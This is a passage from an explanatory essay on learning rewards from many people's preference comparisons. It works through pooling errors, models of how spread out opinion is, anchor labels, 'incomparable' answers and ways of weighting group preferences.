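Suppose these users make up 80% of the total, and reading about the grant is worth −1 point to each of them and 10 points to each of the others. The average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so the chatbot should include the information if the average is what matters. But 80% of the comparisons go against including it, so its learned reward is ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39 relative to leaving it out. This reward matches neither group's value and has the opposite sign to the average.

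If the information were worth only 2 points to each low-income student, the average would be −0.4 and the chatbot should leave the information out. Yet everyone would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no algorithm can always recover the order of the averages from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Mistakes would reveal some of the missing information, as they can for a single judge. If all users were Bradley-Terry judges with a sensitivity of 1, 58% of the comparisons would go against the grant information instead of 80%. The learned reward would still be negative, because low-income students can choose the grant information at most 100% of the time, however much they need it.

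Pooling gives the right order if the differences between people act like random noise with the same distribution for every option. Ratings could recover the averages more generally, but only if everyone used the scale the same way. Ratings would also give more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous.

### Learning the spread of opinion

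A reward model can at least show where people's standards conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a range of possible scores for each answer. One version gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures the spread of opinion:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores.

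They tested these models on a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful answer for half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer for the other half. The table shows how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. It also shows how often each model agreed with people about which answer to an ordinary question was more helpful.

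| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Fixed scores, all data, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, all data, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses a cautious rule that scores each answer near the bottom of its predicted range. An answer that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, so the rule lowers its score. Training the model did not require labels showing which standard lay behind each comparison.

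Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone do not fully determine such a model. Means of 2 and 1 with spreads of 1 predict that people prefer the first answer 76% of the time, and so do means of 20 and 10 with spreads of 10. Adding a constant to both means doesn't change the prediction either. Neither rescaling nor shifting affects which answer has the higher mean, so both are harmless if the developer only wants to know that. But a developer who wants to flag divisive answers can't tell whether a spread of 10 is large. The scale could also differ from prompt to prompt, like the free constant in an ordinary reward model.

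To fix the scale, Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels, or anchors, such as whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Each label has a threshold on the scale, τ₁ for the lower one and τ₂ for the higher. If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the shares of people who say yes, then

spread = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

mean = τ₁ + spread × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and 84% of people call an answer acceptable while 50% call it good. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the spread and the mean are both 2. If 98% call another answer acceptable and 50% again call it good, the mean is still 2 but the spread is 1. People comparing the two answers would split evenly, but the labels show that opinion is more divided on the first.

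The method beat the alternatives on four datasets in which people's preferences diverge. However, Fang and colleagues derived the labels from existing reward models and language-model judges, so the labels may not reflect how much the original judges disagreed.

### Allowing people not to choose

One person can also be torn between objectives. Christiano and colleagues let people say that they could not compare two clips, then discarded those pairs. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses that answer as evidence that objectives conflict. The judge can prefer either option, call them equally good or call them incomparable.

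The model scores each answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The score for preferring an option is half the sum of its leads on all objectives. The score for "incomparable" rises as the leads differ more from one another, and the score for "equally good" is constant.

Suppose a judge compares two car routes on speed and safety, and can answer "equally good" or "incomparable" instead of choosing one. The score for "equally good" is 0.5, and the score for "incomparable" is a third of the difference between one route's leads on the two objectives. If that route leads by 3 on both, the judge prefers it 88% of the time. If it leads by 3 on speed but trails by 3 on safety, the judge answers "incomparable" 67% of the time. If the routes are identical, the most likely answer is "equally good", at 35%. A Bradley-Terry judge who added up speed and safety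 would choose each route half the time in both of the last two cases, so the extra answers are needed to distinguish a conflict between the objectives from a tie.

Even so, the answers only partly determine the objectives. With enough variety in the comparisons, unlimited answers determine the sum of the objectives. If there are two objectives, the answers also determine each one, except for which is which and the size of the conflict between them, because a judge with twice the conflict and half the sensitivity to it would give the same answers. If there are three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers. For example, a route that is 2 points better than the alternative on speed and 1 point worse on both safety and comfort gets the same answers as one that is equal on speed, 1.73 points better on safety and 1.73 points worse on comfort. Drago and colleagues also assume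 that the developer knows the number of objectives, and they illustrate the method only in a simulated grid.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn one reward function for each named value, shared by everybody, and a separate set of weights for each person. They tested the method on simulated firefighters and on route choices in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. Because each person's goal is still a weighted sum, the method can't represent someone who sets limits, like the taxi company.

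### What is left of the true reward

A single person whose preferences satisfy the five axioms has a true reward. Many people whose preferences don't satisfy them also have one if the state records enough of the past. A learned reward can only approximate the preferences of someone who sets limits or refuses certain trade-offs. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent could lose by training on such an approximation.

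A group has no true reward until somebody decides how to combine its members' preferences. Leike and colleagues set aside the questions of whose preferences count and how to trade them off, and describe reward modelling as compatible with any answer. That may be true in principle, but a developer who pools anonymous comparisons in the usual way has already chosen a rule for combining preferences, the Borda count. Other rules need different data, such as a record of who made each comparison, which would let the developer train a separate reward model for each group.

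Someone still has to decide how to combine those rewards. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group's preferences follow a utility function, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. His theorem does not specify the weights, so someone has to choose them, for example by deciding how many bored students matter as much as one missed grant.
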